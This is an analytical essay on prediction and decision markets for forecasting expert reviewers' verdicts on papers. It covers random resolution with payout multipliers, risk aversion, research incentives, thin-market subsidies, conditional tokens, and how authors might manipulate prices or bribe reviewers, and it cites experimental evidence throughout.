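Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The market's estimated chance of a profit is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar price, the company picks wind, her bet on solar is void, and she earns nothing. So she also claims that wind has no chance. The company then picks solar, and she expects to score 2/9, or about 0.22, for having corrected the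 solar price. Her lie about wind doesn't lower her score because the company never tries wind, but it leaves the company with the worse investment.

Their remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide each score by that chance. Write φ for the chance that the company tries a given option. The expected payment for a forecast about that option is

φ × (1/φ) × E[S] = E[S]

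so the trader can't gain by changing which option the company is likely to choose. Suppose the company picks the option with the higher price 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. It multiplies scores by about 1.1 if it tries the favourite and by 10 if it tries the other. The trader now expects 0.22 for honestly correcting the solar price. If she also lies about wind, she still expects 0.22 from solar but loses 0.32 on wind, which leaves her 0.10 below zero.

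Chen and colleagues also prove that the random choice is necessary under any payment rule. If two experts disagree only about an option that the company will certainly not try, nothing that happens can distinguish between their beliefs, so any given report has the same expected payment for both. A payment rule therefore can't make each of them strictly prefer her own honest report.

The drawback is that the company must sometimes pick the option it thinks is worse. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in an earlier paper, *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, doubted that anyone would believe a manager who promised to occasionally hire the slower of two software developers. Making the bad choice rarer doesn't solve the problem, because it raises the multiplier. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) lists highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses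 among the disadvantages of small probabilities, and looks for a way to avoid the random choice.

A market on verdicts avoids the worst of this problem. If the company builds a solar plant, it will never learn how its wind farm would have done. But Samantha can still review a paper after a foundation has used the market price to reject it. The foundation can therefore follow the price every time, as the immigration agency does in Abramowicz's scheme. It only needs a separate lottery to choose which papers Samantha reviews, and so which bets pay out.

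### Can targeted resolution be repaired in the same way?

Random resolution can keep honest forecasting the best strategy if every question has some chance of being resolved and the organiser knows that chance. Chen and colleagues illustrate their remedy with the example of a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will study for those and neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by dividing the mark for each question by its chance of being picked.

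Samantha can do the same with forecasts near 50%. She multiplies scores by 10 when the chance of a review was 10%, and by 20 when it was 5%. The honest report of 70% then pays 0.79 on average and the report of 50% pays 0.75, so honesty is again the better strategy. The method also works for the plain and contested questions. If the judge multiplies the stakes by 50 on plain questions and by 10 on contested ones, the 9 and 15 yes verdicts count as 450 and 150. That makes 600 out of 1,000, so a trader who can't tell the questions apart still breaks even at the correct price of 60 cents.

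Only the ratio between the multipliers affects whether honest forecasting is the best strategy. Samantha could use 1 and 2 instead of 10 and 20, which would cost her less and reward forecasters less. The sponsor needs a bigger reserve with the larger multipliers. If the most it can lose on a paper is normally $25, a paper with a 1% chance of review could cost it $2,500, because payouts are multiplied by 100.

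This repair fails if Samantha reviews only the ten forecasts she doubts most, because the other ninety then have no chance of review and no multiplier can correct for that. She has to choose some forecasts at random. Suppose she picks eight herself and draws two more by lottery from the other 92. Each of the 92 has about a 2.2% chance of being drawn, so the two she draws count 46 times each, while the eight she picked count once each. The forecasters' incentives are right on average, but the two drawn by lottery carry 92% of the total weight.

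A simpler arrangement separates the payments from the investigations. Samantha draws two papers by lottery from all 100 and pays forecasters only for those. She spends the rest of her time checking whichever forecasts she doubts and correcting them where necessary. Every forecast then has the same chance of earning a payment, so the original proof applies. The drawback is that this chance is only 2%, compared with the 10% she could offer by paying on all ten reviews.

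People who favour targeted resolution rely on competition between bettors more than on the payment rule. Dai (2016) suggested in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions* that a forum use a machine-learning model to set the initial odds on moderators' decisions about each comment. People could bet against the model, and moderators would review the comments on which bettors and the model disagreed most. In reply, Christiano defended his own rule, under which lasting disagreements pay for the moderator's time. He saw no theoretical minimum number of reviews, but noted that bettors need some to learn how the moderator behaves.

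Making bettors pay for the review removes one of the temptations described above. A forecaster who provokes a review just to collect a score gains nothing if the review costs her more than she can expect to win. Yeung and colleagues make a related case for letting anyone pay to have a jury check a price. They expect people to use this option rarely, because the threat of a check should discourage manipulation.

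These are reasonable arguments, and they show why a price can reflect honest forecasts even if nobody checks it: a better-informed rival can make money by trading against a false price. But this works only if such a rival exists and notices the error. One commenter objected to Christiano that his scheme assumes many people are aware of the disputed post. A lottery gives a forecaster a reason to be honest even when she is the only person who has read the paper.

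### Forecasters who dislike risk

Most people don't value money linearly. Under the quadratic score, a report of 50% earns 0.75 whatever the verdict, so someone who dislikes risk will move her report towards 50%. In theory, rare resolution doesn't make this distortion worse. If the lottery doesn't draw the paper, every report pays the same, so she can ignore that case and report as if a review were certain.

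Large multipliers make the distortion from risk aversion worse. A forecaster with total wealth of $1,000, log utility and a belief of 70% does best to report almost exactly 70% if she will receive $10 times her score when the lottery draws the paper. If the organiser multiplies the payment by 100 to make up for a resolution rate of 1%, her best report is about 66%. With a multiplier of 1,000, it is about 63%. The distortion should be smaller if she forecasts many papers and her luck averages out.

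Legal scholars have had the same worry about multiplying damages. Abramowicz (2025), in *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications*, notes that Rosenberg and Shavell refused to go beyond double damages because higher multipliers would put too much risk on both sides. He thinks private arrangements could remove much of that risk, for example if plaintiffs pooled their claims or bought insurance against losing the draw. Forecasters could similarly pool their winnings.

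An organiser could also pay forecasters in chances of winning a fixed prize, so that a score of 0.79 earns a 79% chance of $100. A forecaster who wants the prize should then maximise her expected score, however much she dislikes risk. But this assumes that she treats one lottery inside another as expected utility theory says she should. The claim that she will report as if a review were certain relies on the same assumption.

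Experimental economists often rely on that second claim when they ask participants to make many decisions and then pay them for one, chosen at random. This works if replacing any one decision with another that the participant likes better always gives her a set of decisions she likes better overall. Whether people behave this way is disputed. *Validated RIS* (Calford and Chakraborty, 2025) lists six earlier studies that found behaviour consistent with truthful choice, five that found evidence against it and two with mixed results. Most of these studies used small samples.

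Their own experiment had 1,003 online participants. Participants made 24 decisions, each with about a 2% chance of being paid, and then repeated one decision on its own. Before this last decision, half of them learned that it would certainly determine their payment, and the other half learned that it would not affect their payment.

| Decision | Random payment | Certain payment |
|---|---|---|
| $5 for sure, or an 80% chance of $7 | 82% chose the safer option | 84% |
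| The same choice, but with a 75% chance of getting nothing either way | 73% | 69% |
| A 25% chance of $5, or a 20% chance of $7 | 56% | 75% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but the one in the third could not. Participants split about evenly on the third question when they knew their answer wouldn't affect their pay, so a 2% chance of payment brought their choices closer to the ones people make without an incentive. That looks more like carelessness than strategy. Random payment also made people less accurate at a dot-counting task, and they spent much less time on each answer.

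None of these tasks asked for a probability, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasters. They are still relevant because choosing a report under a scoring rule means choosing between gambles, with 50% the safe choice and reports further from 50% riskier. The experiment suggests that when resolution is rare, some forecasters' reports will be noisier than the theory predicts, or biased in ways that vary from question to question. It gives no reason to expect that forecasters will systematically lie.

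How an organiser presents the questions may also matter. Calford and Chakraborty cite earlier work finding that random payment is more likely to distort people's choices when they see all the choices in one list, because they tend to treat the list as a single decision. An organiser with 100 papers should probably show them to forecasters one at a time.

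## How rarely can questions be resolved, and how thin can trading be, before prices mean little?

When questions are rarely resolved, forecasters may report their beliefs honestly and still be poorly informed. Stating a belief takes no effort, but forming a good one takes time, and a forecaster will spend that time only if she expects the market to pay her enough for it.

### When research pays

Suppose a forecaster has seen only a paper's title and thinks there is a 50% chance that Samantha will give the paper a 7 or more. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster reports 50% and scores 0.75. Reading the paper would take an hour of her time, which is worth $20, and would move her estimate to either 70% or 30%. Her expected score would be 0.79 in both cases.

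Write m for the dollars the organiser pays per point of score, G for the expected gain in score from the research, and c for its cost. The research is worth doing only if

p × m × G > c

Here G is 0.04 and c is $20, so m must exceed $500 if Samantha reviews every paper, $5,000 if she reviews 10% of them, and $50,000 if she reviews 1%.

Under the quadratic rule, G is the average squared distance that the research moves her belief, here 0.2², or 0.04. Research that would move her to 90% or 10% has a G of 0.16, so it needs only a quarter of the payment. As resolution becomes rarer, forecasters therefore give up research that would slightly refine a forecast before they give up research that could overturn it.

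The organiser shouldn't pay these sums on the whole score. At $5,000 a point and a resolution rate of 10%, someone who reports 50% on every paper without reading any would earn an average of $375 a paper. If the organiser subtracts 0.75 from every score, that person earns nothing and the hour of reading earns $20 on average. An automated market maker has the same effect, because it pays only for improvements on the previous price.

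With that correction, the organiser pays forecasters an average of $20 a paper for their research, whatever the resolution rate. A market also adds a risk that the condition above leaves out. If a rival has already moved the price to 70%, a trader who spends an hour reading the paper and also arrives at 70% earns nothing.

### Larger payments and who bears the risk

The obvious reply to rare resolution is to multiply payments by 1/p, as Chen and colleagues do in decision markets. This is what the forecaster then faces after an hour's reading has taken her from 50% to 70%:

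| Resolution rate | Payment per point | If the lottery draws the paper and she is right | If the lottery draws it and she is wrong | Chance that she gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500 | gains $80 | loses $120 | 0% |
| 10% | $5,000 | gains $800 | loses $1,200 | 90% |
| 1% | $50,000 | gains $8,000 | loses $12,000 | 99% |

Every row averages $20. But in the last row she has to risk $12,000 for an hour's work, and the organiser would need a deposit to be sure she could pay. Many capable forecasters don't have that much to risk. Those who do may report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe, as risk-averse forecasters do when the multiplier is large.

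In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) designed a contract that shifts this risk to the organiser. Traders buy it outright and can lose only what they paid. At a resolution rate of 1%, a contract might cost 60 cents and pay $100 if the lottery draws the paper and Samantha gives it a 7 or more. A buyer who thinks a 7 or more is 70% likely expects to get 70 cents back. But the organiser may owe $100 on every contract it has sold, and since it doesn't know how many people will buy, it can't be sure that any reserve it sets aside at the start will be enough. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on this risk.

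A forecaster can also let her luck average out over many papers, but this takes a long time. In the example above, her expected winnings reach two standard deviations above zero only after the lottery has drawn nearly 90 of the papers she has read. She would have to read about 880 papers at a resolution rate of 10%, and about 8,800 at 1%. At an hour each, 8,800 papers would take more than four years of full-time work.

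The organiser faces the same problem when it checks the prices. It needs roughly 85 verdicts to tell forecasts of this quality from an uninformed 50%, however many questions there are. Samantha gets only ten reviews per batch, so she would have to pool the results of eight or nine batches.

### One method for many questions

Some research applies to more than one paper. If a method costs C to develop and improves the expected score by G on each of n papers, it is worth developing when

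p × n × m × G > C

The product p × n is the expected number of verdicts, so the resolution rate no longer matters by itself. Suppose a forecaster spends $200 worth of time reading Samantha's past reviews to learn how harshly she marks small surveys, and this improves the average forecast by 0.01 points. With 100 papers and 10 reviews, the organiser must pay more than $2,000 a point to make the research worthwhile. With 10,000 papers and 100 reviews, that threshold falls to $200 a point, even though the resolution rate has fallen from 10% to 1%.

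The drawback is that forecasters will study what the papers have in common and neglect what is specific to each. When few questions are resolved, forecasters profit from learning how Samantha treats small surveys, but not from checking the arithmetic in one particular paper. Prices might then be accurate on average but inaccurate for the unusual papers that most need a careful reading.

Cheap software lowers the cost instead. If a program can read a paper for 2 cents and gain the same 0.04, the payment per point needs to exceed only $50 at a resolution rate of 1%, or $500 at 0.1%. Yeung and colleagues expect the traders in their market to be AIs. Using software is probably the best answer to the problem of effort, but it works only where the program can find what the judge would find. If a verdict depends on writing to the authors or rerunning an experiment, somebody has to pay for that too.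 And if most traders run similar programs, they will make similar mistakes, which trading against one another won't reveal.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a more radical answer, which is to pay forecasters without any verdict by scoring them against a later, better-informed forecaster.

### Do people work for a small chance of being paid?

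The effort condition assumes that a 10% chance of $10 motivates people as much as a certain $1. Economists have tested this directly, because paying only some participants makes their experiments cheaper.

González-Jiménez (2024), in *Incentive contracts when agents distort probabilities*, had 172 students add up sets of five two-digit numbers in ten four-minute rounds. One group earned €0.25 for every correct sum. Another earned €2.50 per correct sum, but only in one round, which a computer picked at random at the end. Two more groups earned money for three or five random rounds, at rates that kept the expected cost about the same.

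| Rounds paid | Pay per correct sum | Average number of correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | €0.25 | 81.4 |
| Five at random | €0.50 | 83.8 |
| Three at random | €0.85 | 87.9 |
| One at random | €2.50 | 98.1 |

Students with a 10% chance of pay for each round did 21% more sums than those with certain pay. Results when three or five rounds were paid didn't differ reliably from those with certain pay. When González-Jiménez had the students choose between lotteries, they tended to treat small probabilities as larger than they were, which would explain the extra effort.

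A much larger experiment found the opposite at a lower probability. In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) paid 9,861 online workers a flat $1 to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Workers scored a point for each pair of presses, and the bonus for points varied between groups of about 550 people.

| Bonus per 100 points | Average points |
|---|---|
| None | 1,521 |
| A tenth of a cent | 1,883 |
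| 1% chance of $1 | 1,896 |
| 50% chance of 2 cents | 1,977 |
| 1 cent | 2,029 |
| 10 cents | 2,175 |

The 1% chance of a dollar was worth a cent on average, but it produced only about as much effort as a guaranteed tenth of a cent. It still raised effort about three quarters as much as a guaranteed cent did. Half of the 208 academic specialists who predicted the results expected the 1% chance to produce more effort than the guaranteed cent.

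The two results may not conflict. The students knew they would be paid for one of their rounds, but most of the online workers could expect no bonus. A forecaster who covers 100 papers, ten of which the lottery will draw, is in much the same position as the students, while someone who forecasts a single paper at a resolution rate of 1% is more like the online workers.

Other experiments paid a random fraction of participants and looked at their choices instead of their effort. Aydogan, Berger and Théroude (2024), in *Pay all subjects or pay only some?*, found that people made similar choices about risky and ambiguous prospects whether experimenters paid everyone or only 10%. *Shall we pay all* reports a similar result for a game in which one person decides how to split €10 with another. March, in *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well*, found that the size of the payoff mattered more to most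 participants than the chance of receiving it, and recommended high payoffs with a small chance of selection.

One conflicting result comes from a working paper on the US Federal Trade Commission's website. Freeborn, McAlvanah and Anderson report that participants took more risks when only some of them would be paid than when all of them would be. But participants who might not be paid took fewer risks than people who were certain to be paid smaller stakes with the same expected value. They seem to have only partly discounted the stakes for the chance of not being paid.

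These experiments suggest that a resolution rate of 10% is workable, with some loss of effort at 1%. They provide little evidence about rates like the 0.01% in Buterin's plan for moderating posts. They probably also understate the problem, because their participants had already agreed to take part, whereas a forecaster who doubts that an hour's reading will pay can skip the paper. The online workers scored 1,521 points with no bonus, three quarters of what they scored when guaranteed a one-cent bonus.

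### What it costs to keep a thin market open

Even forecasters who have done their research need someone to trade with. In *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Hanson (2013) measures thinness by the number of estimates the market needs per trader. DAGGRE, a forecasting project on world events that ran from 2011 to 2013, had about 100 open questions and 300 users a month, or one question for every three users. Its planned successor, SciCast, aimed for the same ratio, with 1,000 questions and 3,000 users. Five forecasters covering Samantha's 100 papers would mean 20 questions per forecaster, about 60 times DAGGRE's ratio.

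The standard remedy is an automated market maker that uses the logarithmic rule from Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). A trader who moves the price of a yes from r₀ to r₁ receives

b × ln(r₁ / r₀) if the verdict is yes

b × ln((1 − r₁) / (1 − r₀)) if the verdict is no

where ln is the natural logarithm and b is a dollar amount that the organiser chooses. With b at $100, a trader who moves the price from 50% to 70% gains $33.65 if the verdict is yes and loses $51.08 if it is no.

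As with the quadratic version, the organiser owes only the last trader. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives its maximum loss, which occurs if the price starts at 50% and ends at certainty on the correct answer:

b × ln(1 / 0.5) = b × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × b

With b at $100, that is about $69.30 a question. An organiser with 1,000 questions could lose up to about $69,300 if it resolves them all. If it resolves 50 and refunds the bets on the rest, it can lose at most about $3,470. If it instead gives each question an independent 5% chance of being resolved, the number of verdicts varies, and its maximum loss averages about $3,470.

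Resolving fewer questions reduces the subsidy only as much as it reduces the reward for research, because the subsidy is what pays the forecasters. An hour of reading that moves a trader from 50% to 70% or 30% earns her $8.23 on average if the organiser is sure to resolve the question, and 41 cents if the chance is 5%. Neither amount covers her $20 for the hour. To cover it at a resolution rate of 5%, b would have to be about $4,860, and the organiser could lose about $168,000 on the 50 resolved questions. If it resolved all 1,000, a b of $243 would be enough, and the maximum loss would be about the same.

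The essay *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* concludes that b should reflect how important a question is. It also suggests lowering b once key information becomes public, so that the organiser doesn't pay for information it could get for free. An organiser with a fixed budget could therefore set a high b on the 20 papers that a foundation will use for its grants, and a low b on the other 80.

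### How far one trade moves the price

The choice of b also determines the market's liquidity, meaning how much money it takes to move the price. Suppose the price starts at 50% and one trader spends $50 on yes contracts.

| b | Organiser's maximum loss | Price after a $50 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $6.93 | 99.7% |
| $100 | $69.31 | 69.7% |
| $1,000 | $693 | 52.4% |
| $10,000 | $6,931 | 50.2% |

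With b at $10,000, the price has hardly moved. If this trader was the only one who read the paper and she could spare only $50, readers will see a price of about 50%, still roughly the organiser's starting value, and conclude that nobody knows anything.

With b at $10, she could set almost any price she liked. If she believes the probability is 70%, she will stop there, after spending about $5. But a careless trader can move the price just as far for the same $5, and a wrong price will stay wrong unless someone else is paying attention. A low b also makes trading expensive. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (2010) notes that it widens the gap between buying and selling prices. Someone who buys ten contracts from a starting price of 50% pays an average of 62 cents each when b is $10, but 51 cents when b is $100.

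A different pricing formula can't remove this trade-off. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) proves that if two market makers have the same maximum loss, one that offers more liquidity at some prices must offer less at others.

Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, worked out how b affects accuracy. They split the error in a price into three parts:

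- Sampling error, which arises because there are only so many traders and each has an imperfect estimate. It shrinks roughly with the square root of their number, so four times as many traders halve it.
- Market-maker bias, which is the gap between the price that traders would settle on among themselves and the one they settle on with the market maker. It grows roughly in proportion to b.
- Convergence error, which arises because the price is still moving when someone reads it. It fades with each trade, but more slowly when b is small.

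They then simulated a market with ten traders and five possible outcomes. A larger b gave more accurate prices when the market closed after a few trades, but a smaller b did better when trading went on for longer. They found that setting b in proportion to the total cash traders are willing to spend keeps the bias constant. This fits the table above, because ten traders who each spend $50 on yes contracts move the price as far with b at $1,000 as one such trader does with b at $100.

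This advice is hard to apply in a market with 1,000 questions, because the organiser can't know which ones will attract ten traders and which will attract none. A question that attracts none will keep its starting price whatever b is, so that price should be a sensible guess. If two thirds of Samantha's past scores were 7 or more, 67% is a better starting price than 50%. An extreme starting price raises the subsidy. With b at $100, the organiser could lose $230 on a paper that starts at 90% if Samantha then scores it below 7.

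Readers also need to know how much trading is behind each price. A price of 50% may reflect real uncertainty about a paper if there have been 20 trades, but if there have been none, it is just the starting price. The organiser can publish the number of traders and the money they have spent, and can use the resolved questions to check whether final prices were more accurate than starting prices.

### Idle money and conditional tokens

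Bets on verdicts tie up money until the verdict arrives, and a refund doesn't make up for the wait. The trader from before, who can buy a contract at 60 cents and believes it is worth 70, expects a profit of 1 cent at a resolution rate of 10%. If the draw is a year away and she could earn 5% interest elsewhere, the purchase costs her 3 cents in lost interest, so she won't make it. She would buy at 60 cents only if she believed the chance of a 7 or more was above 90%, so the price could be 30 points too low without giving anyone a reason to correct it.

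A shorter wait helps a great deal. With the draw a month away, she will buy if she believes the chance is above about 62.5%. If only 1% of questions were resolved, she would have to believe it was above 85%, even with a one-month wait. The organiser could pay interest on deposits to remove the cost of tying up money, but she would still need to have the money.

Delay may also discourage effort directly. When DellaVigna and Pope promised the online workers their 1-cent bonus in two or four weeks instead of within a day, the workers scored slightly fewer points.

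Yeung and colleagues found a way to free most of the idle money. Suppose the lottery will draw s of n questions. Anyone can exchange one dollar for a set of n conditional tokens, one for each question. Each token pays 1/s dollars if the lottery draws its question. Exactly s tokens will pay, so a full set is always worth one dollar.

With 100 papers and 10 reviews, a trader can use the same dollar to bet on every paper. She exchanges it for 100 tokens, one per paper, each of which pays 10 cents if its paper is reviewed and nothing otherwise. Each token then serves as the currency in its paper's market. She can split it into two parts, one worth more the higher the verdict and the other worth more the lower it is, and sell the part she thinks is overpriced.

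Suppose she wants to have $10 at stake on each of the 100 papers. With ordinary called-off bets, she must put up $1,000, and she gets $900 back because the lottery draws only ten papers. With conditional tokens, she puts up $100 and receives 100 tokens for each paper, which are together worth $10 if the lottery draws that paper. In general, conditional tokens reduce the money she needs to a fraction equal to the resolution rate, here a tenth.

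This also makes trading worthwhile for the trader who was losing 3 cents in interest to make 1 cent. If she buys one contract at 60 cents on each of 100 papers, she ties up $60 for a year, which costs her $3 in interest for an expected profit of $1. With tokens, she ties up only $6 and loses 30 cents in interest for the same expected profit.

The organiser saves money in the same way. If it kept a separate reserve for each of 1,000 questions, with a maximum loss of $69.30 on each, it would have to set aside $69,300. If it will resolve exactly 50, it can instead split about $3,470 into tokens that cover all 1,000. Yeung and colleagues point out that it also doesn't need to fund trading between the tokens and ordinary money, because anyone can exchange a dollar for a full set of tokens, or the reverse.

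But specialists need more money to bet with tokens. Someone who understands only three of the papers can stake $1 on each with $3 of called-off bets. With tokens she needs $10, because she has to buy full sets and leave the other 97 kinds of token unused, unless she can find a buyer for them. Tokens save money only for traders who bet on more papers than the lottery will draw, so they are better suited to software that prices every paper than to a scientist who knows one subfield well.

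### Tournaments as an alternative

A forecasting tournament avoids many of these problems. Forecasters don't need anyone to trade with, the organiser doesn't have to choose b, and nobody has to put up money. The first person to consider a paper can state 70%, and a second can state 40% without paying to move the price. The organiser sees both forecasts and learns that the two people disagree.

Markets and tournaments differ less than they seem to when hardly anyone trades. Hanson designed market scoring rules to work as market makers when there are many traders and as simple scoring rules when there are few. A lone trader facing the market maker is therefore in much the same position as the only entrant in a tournament.

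With several forecasters, a tournament costs more than a market because it pays each of them for the same discovery. If five people each spend an hour on a paper, value that hour at $20, and all conclude 70%, the organiser has to pay them $100 in total to cover their time. A market pays only the first person to trade on that estimate. Whether the other $80 is wasted depends on how much the organiser values independent opinions, since five people who reach 70% separately are stronger evidence than one.

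Tournaments that give prizes only to the best entries also encourage competitors to submit several models and collect a prize for whichever turns out to be accurate. This was partly why Yeung and colleagues moved from a modelling competition to a market. The competition also required an answer for every project, while a market lets people bet only on projects they have an opinion about. An organiser could fix both faults without a market by paying each forecaster under a proper scoring rule for improving on a starting estimate and letting people skip questions. The organiser would still have to stop people from collecting several payments for one forecast by submitting it under different names.

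Gooen's scheme for Samantha's reviews would need forecasts on thousands of items, and he doubted that markets could work at that scale. In 2018 he said he hadn't seen anyone subsidise prediction markets well for even a few dozen useful questions. He also thought trading took more effort per question than stating a probability. Cheaper software has since weakened his point about effort, because a program can easily place 1,000 small trades. But whoever wants forecasters to investigate each question still has to pay for the investigation.

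## Can someone with a stake bend the price or the verdict?

If a foundation uses the forecasts to award grants, authors have a reason to tamper with them. An author can trade on her own paper until its price looks good, or try to change what Samantha concludes. These attacks need different defences, and the obvious defence against the first makes the second more profitable.

### What it costs to push a price

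Suppose well-informed traders think a paper has a 40% chance of getting a 7 or more, and its author wants to raise the price from 40% to 70%. With the logarithmic market maker and b at $100, she has to buy about 125 contracts for $69. She pays an average of 55 cents for contracts worth 40 cents, so she expects to lose 15 cents on each if the lottery draws the paper, and she gets her money back if it doesn't.

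expected loss = p × (average price paid − true chance) × number of contracts

This comes to $19.20 if Samantha reviews every paper, $1.92 if she reviews 10% of them, and 19 cents if she reviews 1%. The author's benefit doesn't shrink with p, because the foundation uses the price of every paper, whether or not Samantha reviews it. So pushing a price is very cheap when the organiser resolves few questions and refunds the other bets.

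Even full resolution wouldn't deter an author with much to gain. If a good price is worth $500 to her, she will accept a loss of $19.20. To make the push cost $500 at a resolution rate of 10%, the organiser would have to set b at about $26,000, and could then lose about $18,000 on each paper it resolves. Realistically, the organiser must rely on other traders to notice the false price and push it back.

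### Do manipulators pay for their own correction?

The standard reply to fears of manipulation is that manipulators lose money to the traders who correct the price. A trader who knows that the right price is 40% can sell at 70%. If she brings the price all the way back to 40%, she expects to win the $19.20 that the author expects to lose. Buterin relies on this argument in *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*, where spammers' bets reward the readers who bet against them.

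*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who wants the price to be near a target that the other traders are unsure of. The other traders correct for the push they expect from her, so her average push has no effect. The unpredictable part of her trading creates profits for better-informed traders, so more people find it worthwhile to become informed. The price can therefore end up more accurate than it would have been without her.

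Laboratory evidence is mixed. In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter ran experimental markets where some traders had an incentive to distort the price. As Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) recount in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, the other traders anticipated the biased orders and discounted them, so prices were as accurate as before. But Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price could make it uninformative and mislead people who relied on it. Both experiments gave traders their private information, whereas Samantha's forecasters have to spend an hour reading.

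The best field evidence comes from *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025). The experiment used 817 markets on Manifold, where people bet a play currency that they could at the time convert into charitable donations. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned each market to receive a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a bet that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet. If other traders had fully corrected these bets, the gap between the raised and lowered markets would have closed.

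| Time since the bet | Gap between raised and lowered markets |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the distortion remained after two months. Prices recovered more slowly where fewer people traded. After a week, 33% of the change had reversed in markets with more traders than the median, compared with 17% in the rest. The figure was 47% for markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus and 23% for the others. Both differences are only borderline significant, but they match the model Rasooly and Rozzi had worked out beforehand. In that model, a distortion lasts longer if traders treat the price as evidence, and it never fades if they adopt the price as their own estimate.

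They repeated the experiment on 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, shifting prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again moved part of the way back within a week, perhaps faster than in the first experiment, though the sample was too small to be sure.

These bets were small and carried no information, and a manipulator who trades repeatedly might do better. A very large jump in the price might do worse, because traders may find it implausible. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates a rich, biased trader among people who partly follow the price. It also points out that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from markets that strictly limited how much any one person could bet, which is a reason for caution about older successes.

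### When hardly anyone is watching

Samantha's market would be easier to manipulate than Manifold. Every Manifold market in the main experiment already had at least ten traders, with an average of 27, and traders could expect nearly every question to resolve. A paper in Samantha's batch might have five forecasters, a 10% chance of a review and no forecast on any other site to compare with.

At that resolution rate, a trader who corrects the price after the author pushes it up expects to earn $1.92. If her time is worth $20 an hour, that pays for less than six minutes of reading. At a rate of 1%, her expected earnings pay for about 35 seconds. If she hasn't read the paper, she can't tell whether the price rose because the author bought contracts or because somebody found the paper impressive, so she may reasonably move her estimate towards 70%.

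The argument that manipulators fund their correctors holds in thin markets only when correction costs very little, either because a rival has already read the paper or because it can do so cheaply. A program that can judge a paper for 2 cents would profit from correcting the author at a resolution rate of 1%, where the expected earnings are 19 cents. At Buterin's rate of 0.01%, the expected earnings fall to a fifth of a cent, and the program would lose money.

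Manipulation can also do harm without changing any prices. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, had participants act as managers who could use a market's price to choose a policy. Managers relied on prices too little when manipulators were present, and suspicion of manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market. A foundation that suspects that authors are trading on their own papers might likewise ignore good prices.

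### Larger payouts make a verdict worth buying

An organiser can make pushing the price expensive again by multiplying payouts by 1/p, where p is the chance that a question is resolved. The same multiplier makes research worthwhile when resolution is rare. But the author who has pushed the price also holds contracts that pay if the verdict is 7 or more, so larger payouts give her more to gain from changing the verdict.

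| Arrangement | Expected cost of pushing the price from 40% to 70% | Profit from a favourable verdict, once the lottery has drawn the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Every paper reviewed | $19.20 | $56 |
| 1% reviewed, ordinary payouts | 19 cents | $56 |
| 1% reviewed, payouts multiplied by 100 | $19.20 | about $5,600 |

With ordinary payouts, hardly anyone would bribe a reviewer over $56, but the multiplier raises that to $5,600, which may be more than Samantha earns for 40 hours' work.

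The simplest way to profit is to bet on papers and then judge them. Buterin worried that Doug, his moderator, could do this with posts, deciding them in his own favour. The lottery doesn't prevent it, because a judge can bet on every paper. If the price is 40 cents on each of the 100 papers, Samantha can buy a contract on each, give a 7 to whichever ten the lottery draws, and make 60 cents on each of those, with refunds on the other 90.

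*Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want information, because it makes prices more accurate. This is true of someone who only knows the outcome early. If Samantha trades on how she honestly expects to mark a paper, the price better forecasts her honest verdict. But once she holds a bet, she has a reason to change the verdict, and the price then forecasts a verdict influenced by her bet, which isn't what people wanted to know.

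Such cases can involve little money. *Mantic Monday* recounts how Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out words from a betting market, worth about $50,000, on what he would say. He later called this trolling. According to Fortune (2026), US regulators are investigating George Santos, a former congressman, for possible insider trading after he bet on a market related to his attendance at a presidential speech. He had said he would attend and later blamed a delayed flight for his absence.

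### What a late, secret lottery prevents

Someone who isn't a judge has to influence one to change the verdict, which is difficult when a lottery picks the papers and judges and nobody knows the result. Suppose the organiser closes trading, draws 10 papers out of 100, and then randomly picks three reviewers from a pool of 60 to judge each one. The verdict is the median of their scores, so a briber needs two of the three to control it.

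If she pays 30 of the 60 reviewers $100 each in advance, she spends $3,000. The lottery draws her paper 10% of the time, and when it does, she has an even chance of controlling the panel. Her overall chance of success is therefore 5%, which works out to an average of $60,000 per verdict. If she learns the names of the three reviewers after the draw, she can buy the same verdict for $200 by paying two of them.

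She could get around part of this by promising to pay only reviewers who end up on the panel and vote her way. She owes nothing if the lottery picks another paper. But she has to make the promise to dozens of people, any of whom could report her, and they have to believe she will pay. Software that holds her money and releases it automatically would solve the problem of trust.

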